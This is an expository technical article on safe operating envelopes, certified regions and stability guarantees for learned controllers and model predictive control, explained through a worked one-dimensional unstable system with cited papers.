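# Safe operating envelopes for learned controllers and planners

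## Controllers, planners and the regions in which they work

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a physical system and sets its inputs, such as the brakes of a car or the motor currents of a robot arm. A planner is a controller that simulates possible futures before it picks an input. Engineers now build many controllers and planners with machine learning. They train a neural network either to set the inputs directly or to estimate future penalties for a planner to use.

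Few controllers work from every starting condition. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no braking program can prevent a crash. A controller's *safe operating envelope* is the set of starting states from which it brings the system to its target, or keeps it near the target, without breaking a limit. Tests can find starting states that fail, but they cannot cover all the states between the ones tested. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, therefore argue that learned controllers in cars, robots and power systems need formal proof as well as good test results.

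### The closed loop and a running example

The *state* x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines its future behavior. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. The *control* u is the list of inputs. Time advances in steps, and a function f gives the next state, f(x, u). A *policy* is a rule that assigns a control to every state. A trained network that maps measurements to motor commands is a policy. A planner is also a policy, because its computation produces one control for the current state.

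When a policy π chooses the control, the next state is f(x, π(x)), which depends only on the current state x. Control theorists call this map the *closed loop*. The *target* is the state where the closed loop should come to rest, by convention zero. *Limits* restrict the controls (a motor has a maximum torque) or the states (a car must stay clear of a wall).

One small system runs through everything that follows, because a reader can check each claim about it by hand:

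next state = 2x + u, with |u| ≤ 1, and a cost of x² + u² at each step.

The state is a single number that doubles at every step without control, so the system is unstable. The cost function penalizes distance from the target and control effort. The policy u = −1.5x would give a next state of 0.5x, halving the distance each time, but at x = 0.9 it gives a control of −1.35, which exceeds the limit. The usual remedy is a clamp. A hard clamp replaces any value beyond the limit with the limit, while a smooth clamp, such as tanh, bends the output gradually. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a clamp makes any control law admissible. The law may still be ineffective, and the two kinds of clamp give different results near the edge of the envelope.

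### Stability is one thing and safety another

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the standard definitions. The target is *stable* if, for any chosen distance, a state that starts close enough to the target stays within that distance of it for all time. It is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and every state that starts close enough converges to it. For a linear closed loop with one state x, where the next state is a constant times x, the target is asymptotically stable exactly when the constant's absolute value is less than 1.

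Asymptotic stability guarantees convergence only from states close enough to the target. A proof of it does not, on its own, establish whether "close enough" means a metre or a micrometre.

Hobbs and colleagues use "safety" to mean that the state satisfies its limits now and at every later time. A safe system need not converge. In the running example, applying full control, u = −1, at x = 1 gives a next state of 2 − 1 = 1. Keeping u = −1 therefore holds the system at x = 1 for ever, which is safe under any limit that permits x = 1, even though the system never moves towards the target.

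A safe envelope can have holes, even in one dimension with a simple controller. Suppose the next state is 2x + u, the policy is u = −2.5x with a hard clamp, and the state must not cross a wall at x = −0.1. Near the target at zero, the next state is −0.5x, so the state converges but overshoots the target at each step. A start at 0.3 goes to −0.15, through the wall. A start at 0.5 is safe because the clamp holds the control at −1, which makes the next state exactly zero. The safe starts run from −0.1 to 0.2, from 0.45 to 0.6, from 0.725 to 0.8, and so on in ever narrower bands towards 1. A successful test far from the target is therefore no evidence that states nearer the target are safe.

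### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* contains the states from which some permitted sequence of controls can reach the target without breaking a limit. No controller can do this from any other state, so every safe operating envelope lies within the set. The set depends only on the system and its limits.

In the running example (without the wall), the recoverable set is |x| < 1. If x is 1 or more, the strongest push towards zero is u = −1, which gives a next state of 2x − 1. The excess over 1 doubles from x − 1 to 2(x − 1), so full control can hold the state in place at exactly x = 1 but cannot stop it growing from any larger value. If x is between 0 and 1, full control doubles the gap between x and 1 at each step, and the state soon falls to 1/2 or below. From there, u = −2x is within the limit and brings the state to zero in one step. Negative states are the mirror image.

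The same calculation shows that the state can reach the target in one step from |x| ≤ 1/2, two from |x| ≤ 3/4, three from |x| ≤ 7/8, and k from |x| ≤ 1 − 1/2ᵏ. These are the *k-step backward reachable sets* of the target. If some control can keep the state inside the target, the sets only grow with k. *On the Convergence of the Backward Reachable Sets* (2022) studies whether, and how fast, such sets grow to fill the largest possible set for linear systems in general. In this example they do, and the remaining gap halves with each extra step.

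Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, call the corresponding object a *reach-avoid set*, the set of states from which some policy reaches a target region in finite time without entering a failure region on the way. They distinguish it from the *viability kernel*, the largest set of states from which some control can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. With the limit |x| ≤ 2, the viability kernel of the running example is |x| ≤ 1. It includes the endpoints because full control can hold the state there, whereas the recoverable set excludes them.

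Those two points are a technicality, but the states beyond them are a more serious problem. A start at x = 1.01 is well within the limit |x| ≤ 2, and with full control the state stays within it for six steps, moving through 1.02, 1.04, 1.08 and so on up to 1.64. At the seventh step it reaches 2.28. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a controller that only avoids failure at each step can reach states from which failure is already unavoidable. Here, a monitor that checks only whether the current state is within the limit would raise the alarm about seven steps too late.

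### How the regions nest

The other regions are defined for a particular closed loop. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety, as they define it, has no meaning without a specified controller, and the same is true of convergence.

The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. Its definition ignores limits on the state, so for the overshooting policy above it is all of |x| < 1, whether or not there is a wall. The envelope includes only those states from which the trajectory also never breaks a limit. The two sets coincide when the only limit is on the control and the controller respects it by construction. For motors and valves that saturate, Hu and Lin (2001), in *Stabilization on Null Controllable Region*, call the size of the region of attraction the key issue. In the running example, a linear policy could converge from every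 starting state if there were no limit on the control.

An *invariant set* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. *An alternative approach for stability analysis of discrete time nonlinear dynamical systems* (2017) proves that the region of attraction is invariant. If the trajectory from x converges, so does the trajectory from the next state, because it is the same trajectory without its first entry. The envelope is invariant by the same argument. However, not every invariant set lies in the envelope. With full control at x = 1, the set containing only the state 1 is invariant, but the state never gets closer to zero.

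For anything more complicated than the running example, nobody can write the envelope down exactly. Engineers settle for a *certified region*, a set of states that they have proved to lie inside it. The order is then

certified region ⊆ envelope ⊆ recoverable set.

A poor proof method makes the certified region smaller than the envelope. If this is the larger gap, the controller may be fine and the engineer needs a better proof. A poor controller makes the envelope smaller than the recoverable set. If that gap is larger, the engineer needs a better controller, because a better proof would not enlarge the envelope.

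The literature does not use these names consistently. In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) use *safe robust domain of attraction* for what amounts to the envelope under disturbances, the set of states from which every trajectory converges to the target within the limits, whatever the disturbance. Their target is a set instead of a point because a system under constant disturbance may never settle exactly. They use "region of attraction" for any invariant subset of that domain that contains the target, which is much closer to a certified region. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) defines "recoverable set" in terms of one fixed backup policy, which can make the set smaller than the one defined here but never larger.

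### Lyapunov functions and certified regions

The standard way to prove that a set lies inside the envelope is to use a *Lyapunov function*, a method the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. The function V assigns a number to each state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step of the closed loop. The usual example is energy in a system with friction, but V need not be a physical quantity.

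A *sublevel set* of V contains all states at which V is at or below a chosen value. If V falls at every step from every state in the set, the state can never climb out over the rim. Li and colleagues state the condition in a form that a computer can check. They fix a box B of states around the target, a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1, and they consider the set S of states in B with V(x) < ρ. For every x in S, two things must hold:

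- the next state lies in B;
- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x).

Then S is a certified region. If a state is in S, the next state lies in B by the first condition, and its value of V is below ρ by the second, so it is also in S. By induction, all later states stay in S. After n steps V is at most (1 − κ)ⁿρ, which shrinks to zero. Since V is zero only at the target, the state must approach the target.

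The condition that the next state lie in the box B is easy to leave out, but a decrease in V does not by itself keep the system from crossing a wall. Consider the overshooting policy with its wall at −0.1, and let V(x) = x². From 0.3 the state moves to −0.15, so V falls from 0.09 to 0.0225, as a Lyapunov function should, but the system goes through the wall. Because time moves in steps, the state can jump over a boundary without ever landing on it. If B runs from −0.1 to 1, requiring the next state to lie in B rules out 0.3, and the largest level that passes is ρ = 0.04. The certified region then runs from −0.1 to 0.2. The separate safe stretches further out are still safe, but this method does not certify them.

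V must decrease at the current state and at every state where V is lower, because the system will move into those states next. The proof therefore uses a whole sublevel set.

Many neural controllers end in a tanh layer, which keeps the output between −1 and 1. A second policy for the running example, without the wall, is u = −tanh(1.618x). Near the target it acts like −1.618x. Further out it approaches full control but never reaches it, and at |x| ≈ 0.895 the control only just balances the growth. The envelope is therefore |x| < 0.895, which lies inside the recoverable set |x| < 1. A controller that instead clamps −1.618x to between −1 and 1 does reach full control, and its envelope is the entire recoverable set.

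For the tanh policy, if we again take V(x) = x² and require the distance to the target to shrink by at least a tenth at each step (κ = 0.19), the condition holds up to about |x| = 0.77. A smaller κ extends the certified region towards |x| = 0.895 but lowers the guaranteed rate of convergence.

| Set of states | What determines it | For the tanh policy | Names elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable set | System and limits | −1 to 1 | Reach-avoid set in Tabbara and colleagues |
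| Envelope | System, limits and controller | −0.895 to 0.895 | Safe robust domain of attraction in Serry and colleagues |
| Certified region | All of these, and the proof | −0.77 to 0.77 | Inner approximation of the region of attraction in Li and colleagues |

In this example, the engineer could pick V and do the algebra by hand. When the loop includes a network with thousands of weights, software has to search for V and check the inequalities over the whole box.

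### The value function and the Bellman equation

Planners approach the problem from the side of cost. The *value function* J*(x) is the least total future cost from state x, over all permitted sequences of controls. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, builds his account of planning on the equation that it satisfies, named after Richard Bellman. For a cost g(x, u) per step and no discount on later costs,

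J*(x) = minimum over permitted u of [ g(x, u) + J*(f(x, u)) ].

The least cost achievable from a state, written J*, is the smallest possible sum of the cost of one step and J* at the state it leads to. A controller with access to J* can therefore act optimally by looking only one step ahead.

Drop the limit on u for a moment and the running example has an exact solution. Try J*(x) = Kx² for some constant K. The best control minimises x² + u² + K(2x + u)². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2Kx/(1 + K), and substituting this back gives K = 1 + 4K/(1 + K), or K² − 4K − 1 = 0. The positive root is K = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.236. Hence:

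- the optimal value function is 4.236x²;
- the optimal control is −1.618x;
- the next state is 0.382x, so each step removes about 62 per cent of the distance to the target.

This value function is also a Lyapunov function. The Bellman equation makes it fall at each step by exactly the cost of that step, here 3.618x², which is positive everywhere except at the target. Much of the stability theory for planners comes from this observation.

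With the limit restored, the control −1.618x stays within it as long as |x| ≤ 0.618, and there the formula 4.236x² remains exact. Outside that interval the formula is too low. From x = 0.9, the clamped controller moves the state through 0.8 and 0.6 with a total cost of about 4.98, while the formula gives 3.43. At |x| ≥ 1 the true cost is infinite, because the state never approaches zero and every step adds more cost. The recoverable set is thus the set of states where the true value function is finite. The formula does not show this boundary and still gives 16.9 at x = 2, far outside the recoverable set. A network fitted only to data from near the target could easily learn something close to 4.236x² and make the same error.

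### Three planners with one form

For most systems J* is out of reach, and planners work with an approximation, which Bertsekas writes J̃. At the current state x₀ the planner chooses ℓ controls to minimise

g(x₀, u₀) + g(x₁, u₁) + … + g(x_{ℓ−1}, u_{ℓ−1}) + J̃(x_ℓ),

applies only u₀, discards the rest, and plans again from the new state. The number ℓ is the *horizon*, or *lookahead*. Model predictive control, rollout and tree search all fit this description. They differ in how they search over the ℓ steps and in where J̃ comes from.

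*Model predictive control* (MPC) developed in the 1960s and 1970s, with important early uses in chemical plants. The controls are typically continuous, and a numerical optimiser does the minimisation. J̃ is the *terminal cost*, which the designer may take from a simplified version of the problem or from a trained network. Limits on the state become constraints in the optimisation, which may then have no solution from some states. Bertsekas notes that engineers usually compute in advance the states in which the system must remain, or else they replace the hard limits with penalties in the cost. Many designs also require the last planned state to lie in a *terminal set*, a condition used in the stability proofs for MPC.

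*Rollout* estimates J̃(x) by simulation. The designer supplies a *base policy*, a simple controller that already works, and J̃(x) is the cost of following it from x onwards. The planner optimises the first step or the first few and simulates the base policy from there. Gerald Tesauro coined the name for his backgammon program, which played out many games from the current position and averaged the scores. The simulations take time, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the lookahead. To save time, a *truncated rollout* simulates the base policy for a limited number of steps and uses an approximate value function to estimate the remaining cost.

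*Tree search* suits problems in which the controls are separate choices, such as moves in a game. Each choice opens a branch that leads to further branches, and the program abandons those that look unpromising. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches a deep and selective tree and scores the positions at its ends with a neural network trained through self-play. The same training also produces a network that can pick a move instantly. Bertsekas observes that the program plays much better with the search than this network does alone, and he attributes the difference to the lookahead, which corrects errors in the trained evaluation. The parallel with control is limited because AlphaZero plans against an opponent who will choose the reply that is worst for it, whereas an MPC controller usually plans against a system whose response it can predict.

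In all three, the closed loop and its envelope depend on both ℓ and J̃. If J̃ equals J*, one step of lookahead is enough. If J̃ differs from J*, the optimised steps may or may not make up for the error.

The term *region of stability* can be confusing because Bertsekas uses it for a set of functions rather than states. The set consists of the approximate value functions J̃ whose lookahead policy is stable. In the running example without the control limit, with J̃(x) = Kx², it is a range of values of K. Bertsekas also uses "stable" in an unusual sense: a policy is stable if its total cost is finite from every state in the state space. Under the limit |u| ≤ 1, no policy for the running example is stable in this sense on the whole line, since every policy has infinite cost from |x| ≥ 1. Restricting the state space to |x| < 1 makes the definition usable again, but this requires knowing the recoverable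 set in advance.

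## Stability proofs for predictive control and the regions they give

A predictive controller plans only N steps ahead, so a plan with a low cost over those steps can still lead to failure later. In the running example, with a horizon of one step and no terminal cost, the plan's cost is x² + u². Setting u = 0 minimizes this cost because it leaves out the next state. The controller makes the same choice at every step, so the state keeps doubling from any start except zero.

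Control theorists prove that a planner avoids this failure either by putting conditions on the last planned state or by showing that the horizon is long enough without them. These conditions usually shrink the envelope but make it easy to certify. Without them, the planner may work from more states than anyone can prove.

### Shifting the old plan by one step

The classical proof uses a terminal set, a terminal cost V_f and a *local controller* κ, a simple policy that works near the target. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023), in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, list the standard conditions. For every state x in the terminal set:

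- x and the control κ(x) respect the limits;
- the next state under κ is again in the terminal set;
- V_f falls by at least the stage cost, so V_f(next state) ≤ V_f(x) − g(x, κ(x)).

Suppose the planner has found a plan from x₀, with controls u₀, …, u_{N−1}, that respects the limits and ends at a state x_N in the terminal set. It applies u₀, and the system moves to x₁. The rest of the plan still leads from x₁ to x_N, but it is one step too short. Appending κ(x_N) gives a full-length plan that respects the limits and ends in the terminal set. The planner therefore has at least one valid plan at x₁ and, by the same argument, at every later state. This property is called *recursive feasibility*. The planner never has to use κ, because the proof only requires that such a controller exists.

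The extended plan also bounds the cost. Let V_N(x) be the cost of the best N-step plan from x, including the terminal cost. Shifting the plan removes the stage cost g(x₀, u₀) and the old terminal cost V_f(x_N). It adds one stage cost under κ and a new terminal cost, which together come to at most V_f(x_N) by the last condition. The best plan from x₁ costs no more than this one, so

V_N(x₁) ≤ V_N(x₀) − g(x₀, u₀).

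Under mild continuity assumptions, V_N is therefore a Lyapunov function on the whole *feasible set*, the set of states from which a valid plan exists, so the feasible set is a certified region. Summing the inequality over all steps shows that the total closed-loop cost is at most V_N(x₀), the cost the planner computed at the start. Most of these guarantees still hold when the solver stops at a valid plan that is not quite optimal.

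In the running example, the natural local controller is the optimal linear one, u = −1.618x. It respects the control limit and shrinks the state for |x| ≤ 0.618, so this interval can serve as the terminal set. With V_f(x) = 4.236x² the last condition holds with equality. As with the backward reachable sets of the target, each extra step halves the distance between the edge of the region and 1, so the feasible set is

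|x| ≤ 1 − 0.382/2ᴺ,

which gives 0.809 for N = 1, 0.905 for N = 2 and 0.952 for N = 3.

From x = 0.8 with N = 1, the planner applies u = −1 and reaches 0.6, inside the terminal set. The cost of this plan is 0.64 + 1 + 4.236 × 0.36 ≈ 3.17. The best plan from 0.6 has a cost of 1.53, so the cost falls by 1.64, exactly the stage cost of the step taken.

From x = 0.85, full control brings the state only to 0.7, which is outside the terminal set, so the optimiser finds no solution and the controller has no output. The certified region and the envelope are therefore the same set for this controller. The states between 0.809 and 1 are recoverable, but a better proof could not add them to the certified region, because the controller has no output there.

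The terminal set alone causes this loss. If the planner keeps the one-step horizon and the terminal cost 4.236x² but drops the terminal set, its policy is the clamped −1.618x, whose envelope is the entire recoverable set. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) states more generally that a terminal constraint usually reduces the region of attraction, and that a large region then typically needs a long horizon.

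Terminal sets are more useful when the state has limits too. For the car heading for a wall, a terminal set of slow-moving states excludes any short plan that ends just before the wall at full speed. The argument also extends easily to new classes of system. Sanfelice and Altın (2026), in *Model Predictive Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, apply it to systems that evolve continuously and also jump, such as a bouncing ball. They describe extending methods without terminal conditions to these systems as an open research direction.

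### Enlarging the terminal set

For a nonlinear system, engineers usually linearise the dynamics at the target, solve the linear problem, and shrink a sublevel set of its value function until the three conditions hold for the real system. Köhler and Allgöwer (2021), in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, note that this is simple but often conservative. The terminal set may be tiny, in which case the horizon must be longer for the predicted state to reach it.

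Each step added to the horizon enlarges the region covered by the stability proof by less than the step before. *On Piecewise Quadratic Terminal Costs for MPC* (Mulagaleti, Houska and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the system with next state ax + u and stage cost x² + u², which is the running example when a = 2 and |u| ≤ 1. When a is greater than 1, each step's gain is the previous step's gain divided by a. In the running example, the fourth step adds only 0.024 to a region that already reaches 0.952.

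Another option is to enlarge the terminal set, but the terminal cost then has to change too. Suppose the designer extends the terminal set to |x| ≤ 0.9, uses the clamped controller there, and keeps the terminal cost 4.236x². The set is invariant, but at x = 0.9 the state moves to 0.8 and the terminal cost falls from 3.43 to 2.71. The stability proof fails because it requires this drop of 0.72 to be at least as large as the stage cost, which is 1.81.

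Mulagaleti and colleagues build a terminal cost that is steep enough on the larger set and still exact near the target. They start from polytopes (sets with flat faces) that permitted controls can shrink by a factor β, between 0 and 1, at each step. In one dimension, the largest such polytope is an interval that extends to m, where 2m − 1 = βm, so m = 1/(2 − β). With β = 0.9, m is 0.909. Their terminal set contains this interval, so even a one-step horizon gives a region that extends to at least 0.955. With the usual terminal set, a three-step horizon reaches slightly less than that.

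The new terminal cost is the usual quadratic cost plus a penalty on how far the controls needed at the corners of the polytope depart from the optimal linear controls. The penalty's minimum weight is proportional to 1/(1 − β²), which is about 5 for β = 0.9 and 50 for β = 0.99. Near the target, the optimal linear controls suffice, so the penalty is zero and the terminal cost equals the true value function. The planning problem remains a convex quadratic programme, which standard solvers can handle.

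A β close to 1 generally gives a larger set, but the heavy penalty then distorts the plan. On an unstable two-state system, Mulagaleti and colleagues measured how far the largest possible invariant set extends beyond the one-step feasible set. The distance fell from 6.71 at β = 0.1 to 0.19 at β = 0.999. From one starting state with a horizon of five, the closed-loop cost was about 2 per cent above the optimum at β = 0.6 and nearly 6 per cent above it at β = 0.999. Neither trend is guaranteed to be monotone on other systems.

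They also tried the method on a linearised chemical reactor with four states. Their planner reached the largest possible region with a horizon of N = 15, while the conventional design needed more than 62. Over a set of difficult starting states, the shorter planner's control cost was 5 per cent higher on average, but it used about two thirds less computing time. The new terminal set has the advantage when a system has both slow and fast modes, because the conventional design then needs a very long horizon.

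### Letting the cost fall by less than the stage cost

Many practical controllers have no terminal set, so the classical proof does not cover them. *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) is one of several papers that analyse such controllers directly. Without a terminal cost, V_N(x) is the least cost of N steps from x. The shifted plan is again one step short, but no drop in terminal cost offsets the cost of the extra step, so V_N may fall by less than the stage cost or even rise.

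*Relaxed dynamic programming* accepts a smaller fall. It requires only that, for some fraction α between 0 and 1 (0 excluded),

V_N(next state) ≤ V_N(x) − α g(x, u).

This is enough for stability. Summing over all steps shows that α times the total cost of the closed loop is at most V_N(x). V_N(x) is at most J*(x), because a plan of N steps omits all later costs. The total cost of the closed loop is therefore at most 1/α times the optimum.

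The remaining task is to find α. *Stability and performance analysis of NMPC* (Köhler, Zeilinger and Grüne, 2021) starts from a bound on how hard the system is to control. For each k, there is a number γ_k such that V_k(x) ≤ γ_k ℓ(x) at every state x, where ℓ(x) is the smallest stage cost possible at x. In the running example, ℓ(x) = x². Let γ be a number at least as large as every γ_k.

A simple version of the proof starts from the fact that the whole plan has cost at most γℓ(x₀). At least one of the N − 1 planned states after x₀, say x_k, must therefore have ℓ(x_k) ≤ γℓ(x₀)/(N − 1). The planner could follow the old plan to x_k and replan from there, and the replanned part would have cost at most γℓ(x_k). The new plan's total cost would then exceed that of the old plan without its first stage by at most γ²ℓ(x₀)/(N − 1). Since ℓ(x₀) is no greater than the stage cost, the required inequality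 holds with α = 1 − γ²/(N − 1), which is positive for a long enough horizon.

In the running example without the control limit, γ is 4.236 and γ² is 17.9, so this argument certifies N = 19. A sharper formula, which Köhler and colleagues take over from earlier work as their Theorem 4, uses all the γ_k:

α_N = 1 − (γ_N − 1) B / (A − B),

where A is the product γ₂γ₃…γ_N and B is the product (γ₂ − 1)(γ₃ − 1)…(γ_N − 1).

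The γ_k come from the same calculation that gave the value function. The lowest possible cost of one step is x², so γ₁ = 1, and each further step replaces K with 1 + 4K/(1 + K). The next values are 3, 4 and 4.2, and the sequence approaches 4.236. For N = 3, A is 12 and B is 2 × 3 = 6, so α₃ = 1 − 3 × 6/6 = −2.

| Horizon N | γ_N | α_N from the formula | Actual fraction | Actual next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
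| 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 | x |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0.92 | 0.5x |
| 4 | 4.2 | −0.97 | 0.99 | 0.4x |
| 5 | 4.231 | −0.33 | 0.999 | 0.385x |
| 6 | 4.235 | 0.08 | 0.9998 | 0.382x |

The formula certifies stability for N ≥ 6, but the loop already converges for N ≥ 3. At N = 2 the state stays where it started, and at N = 1 the loop is unstable.

The gap arises because the formula uses only the numbers γ_k to describe the system. Köhler and colleagues obtain it from a linear programme that searches for the worst sequence of stage costs consistent with those numbers. For N = 3 and x₀ = 1, the worst sequence is 1, 1.5, 1.5, after which the best plan from the next state costs 6. The planned cost rises from 4 to 6, so α₃ = −2. The real plan has stage costs 3.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which also total 4. Most of that total comes from the first control input, which halves the state, so the next plan costs only 1. The worst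 case describes some other system with the same γ_k, and a better estimate would require more information about this one.

The guarantee on cost is just as conservative. At N = 6 it bounds the closed-loop cost at 13 times the optimum, although the actual cost is almost optimal. Even at N = 3, the actual cost is 4.333x², about 2 per cent above the optimum of 4.236x².

With the control limit restored, the planner without terminal conditions at N = 3 applies −1.5x, clamped to the limit, from every state with |x| < 1. It converges from all of them, so its envelope is the entire recoverable set, while the envelope of the three-step planner with a terminal set extends only to |x| = 0.952. However, the larger envelope has no certificate, because the formula gives a negative α₃.

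### When a longer horizon makes things worse

Picking a horizon by trial and ignoring the pessimistic bounds is risky, because adding steps to a working horizon for safety can make the loop unstable. Köhler and colleagues simulated a chain of six masses joined by springs and dampers, with a force on the last mass and a cost mainly on the position of the first. With their initial cost weights, the loop was unstable at N = 2, stable near the target at N = 3, and unstable again at N = 4 and 5.

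The failure was also slow to appear, so a short simulation would not have shown it. With N = 5, the motion was at first almost indistinguishable from that of an optimal controller, but small oscillations then grew until the force was switching between its two limits indefinitely.

For the same weights, the formula could guarantee stability only for horizons far above 100,000. Köhler and colleagues reduced the required horizon to 31 by increasing the weight on the state. They reduced it to a single step by raising the weight on control and using a different measure of distance from the target, but a high weight on control slows convergence. In practice, the analysis may be more useful for choosing the cost function than for choosing the horizon.

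Unstable systems with limits need a further argument, because no single γ works for every state. In the running example, the cost from |x| ≥ 1 grows without bound as the horizon grows. The usual remedy is to assume the bound only in a neighbourhood of the target and to certify a sublevel set of V_N. Köhler and Allgöwer use an argument of this kind. Each planned step outside the neighbourhood adds at least ε > 0 to the cost, so a plan with total cost V has at most about V/ε steps there. The horizon must be long enough to include those steps and the ones needed for the local argument. A larger certified region therefore requires a longer horizon, even without a terminal set.

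The required prediction horizon can be impractically long. For a standard laboratory system of four connected water tanks, which is stable without control, Köhler and Allgöwer calculate that the simple bound requires more than 600 steps. They shorten this greatly by adding a tail generated by a fixed controller, a method related to truncated rollout.

### Terminal costs that only roughly qualify

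Some terminal costs nearly satisfy the classical condition, which puts them between an exact terminal cost and none at all. Köhler and colleagues measure the shortfall by a number ε_f. From every state x, some control must keep the stage cost plus the terminal cost at the next state within (1 + ε_f) V_f(x), where V_f is the terminal cost. The classical condition is ε_f = 0, and a large ε_f means that the terminal cost is a poor estimate of the cost still to come.

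With V_f(x) = 3x² in the running example, again without the control limit, the best single step brings the total cost to 4x², so ε_f = 1/3. The corresponding formula gives α = 0.25 at N = 2, and the guarantee needs two steps instead of six. With V_f(x) = 4x², ε_f is 0.05 and one step is enough. A terminal cost learned from data could also qualify if someone can bound ε_f.

The terminal cost 4.236x² satisfies the classical condition, and choosing a much larger one for extra safety preserves stability in the example but harms performance. With N = 1 and V_f(x) = 10x², the closed-loop cost is 4.45x², 5 per cent above the optimum. With V_f(x) = 100x², it is 16 per cent above. The larger terminal cost overstates the future cost, so the planner applies too much control now to avoid it. In the general bound of Köhler and colleagues, this possible loss grows with the terminal cost and shrinks exponentially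 with the horizon.

A heavy weight on the last state does not always ensure stability either. It works in the running example because a single control action can send the state to zero. In the chain of masses, the force acts on one end only, and no single step can reduce the positions and speeds of all six masses together. A simple terminal weight hardly shortened the guaranteed horizon for that system.

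### A weighted tail in place of a terminal set

*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of proof. Its planner optimises over N + M steps. The first N stage costs have weight 1 and the last M have weight λ ≥ 1. This is equivalent to planning N steps with the terminal cost λV_M, where V_M is the minimum cost of M further steps. The designer does not need a terminal set, a local controller or a separate terminal cost.

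The condition on the tail has to hold only near the target. Let Ω be the set where V_M(x) ≤ β, and suppose that an M-step planner started in Ω makes V_M fall by at least a fraction α of the stage cost. If λ is at least 1/α, then λV_M falls by at least the full stage cost, which is the classical condition on a terminal cost. No constraint requires the first N steps to end in Ω, so the proof still needs a guarantee that they do.

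Perez and colleagues get this guarantee from the cost, adapting an argument of Limón and others from 2006. Suppose the best plan passes through Ω at some step but ends its first N steps outside. From the moment it was in Ω, a plan that stayed there would have cost at most λβ in all. Ending outside costs more than λβ for the tail alone, so the plan was not the best. Hence a best plan that ends outside Ω has never been inside it. If every stage cost outside Ω is at least d, such a plan costs more than Nd + λβ. Turning this round, the set of states with

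V_{N,M}(x; λ) ≤ Nd + λβ

is a certified region, where V_{N,M}(x; λ) is the cost of the best plan. From every state in it the plan ends in Ω, and the shifted-plan argument then supplies both recursive feasibility and a falling cost.

Increasing λ never removes a state from this region. If the weight rises from λ₁ to λ₂ and the plan stays the same, the total cost rises by at most (λ₂ − λ₁)β, because the unweighted cost of the plan's tail is at most β. The threshold rises by exactly (λ₂ − λ₁)β, so the plan's total cost remains within it.

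As the weight λ grows, the region eventually includes every state that some permitted sequence of N controls can bring strictly inside Ω. It never extends beyond the feasible set of an ordinary planner with the same N and terminal set Ω, which contains all states that permitted controls can bring into Ω in N steps.

The cost guarantee weakens at the same time. Perez and colleagues prove that the closed-loop cost is at most V_{N,M}(x; λ), which is at most λ times the optimum. The running example, with its control limit and with N = 1 and M = 3, shows how much of this weakening is an increase in the actual cost. The set Ω is |x| ≤ 2/3, where V₃(x) = 4x² and the three-step planner stays within the limit. The constants are β = 1.778, d = 0.444 and α = 0.923, so the smallest permitted weight is 1.083.

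| Weight λ | Certified region | Cost near the target, relative to the optimum | Guaranteed bound on that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.083 | 0.721 | 1.00 | 1.083 |
| 10 | 0.822 | 1.14 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.832 | 1.18 | 100 |

As the terminal weight λ increases, the certified region grows toward 0.833, the largest state that one step can bring into Ω. The envelope, which is the set of states from which the controller works, stays at |x| < 1 for all three weights. The controller performs somewhat worse as λ increases. The true loss is far below the guaranteed bound, but most of the growth in the certified region occurs by λ = 10.

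Perez and colleagues test the method on a system with two states, in which the second state follows the running example's equation and feeds into the first. The two controls share the limit |u₁| + |u₂| ≤ 1. An M-step planner without limits first becomes stable at M = 6, so they use a tail of that length with N = 10. They calculate α = 0.7608, β = 2.8828 and d = 0.0111, which makes the smallest permitted weight 1.3144.

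They then plot the certified regions for weights of 1.3144, 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000. The regions grow with the weight and remain inside the set of states from which Ω can be reached in ten steps, as the theory requires. The term Nd contributes only 0.11 to the threshold, whereas λβ rises from 3.8 to about 28,800, so nearly all the growth comes from the weight. At the largest weight, the general guarantee only limits the closed-loop cost to 10,000 times the optimum. The example doesn't report closed-loop costs, so the actual loss of performance that comes with the larger regions is unmeasured for this system.

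## Approximate value functions and the errors that lookahead can absorb

The terminal costs discussed so far came from formulas, so their designers could check the conditions of a stability proof. A trained network used as a terminal cost comes without that assurance. Whether the optimised steps make up for the network's errors depends on the direction and shape of those errors as well as their size.

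### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

Bertsekas explains the correction with Newton's method, applied here to the Bellman equation. The method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent, solving the simpler equation, and repeating. In the running example without the control limit, and with estimates of the form J̃(x) = Kx², the Bellman equation becomes K = F(K), where F(K) = 1 + 4K/(1 + K).

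Take any linear policy u = −Lx. Each step costs (1 + L²)x² and leaves the state at (2 − L)x, so the policy's total cost Cx² satisfies

C = 1 + L² + (2 − L)²C.

The right-hand side is a straight line in C. One-step lookahead with the estimate Kx² picks the L whose line is lowest at K, and the height of that line at K is F(K). No line passes below the curve F, so the chosen line is tangent to the curve at K. If the policy is stable, solving the equation for C gives the policy's true cost, and this calculation is one Newton step from K.

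Near a solution, each Newton step roughly squares the error. In this example the algebra gives, for K above 1,

C − 4.236 = 0.764 (K − 4.236)² / ((1 + K)² − 4).

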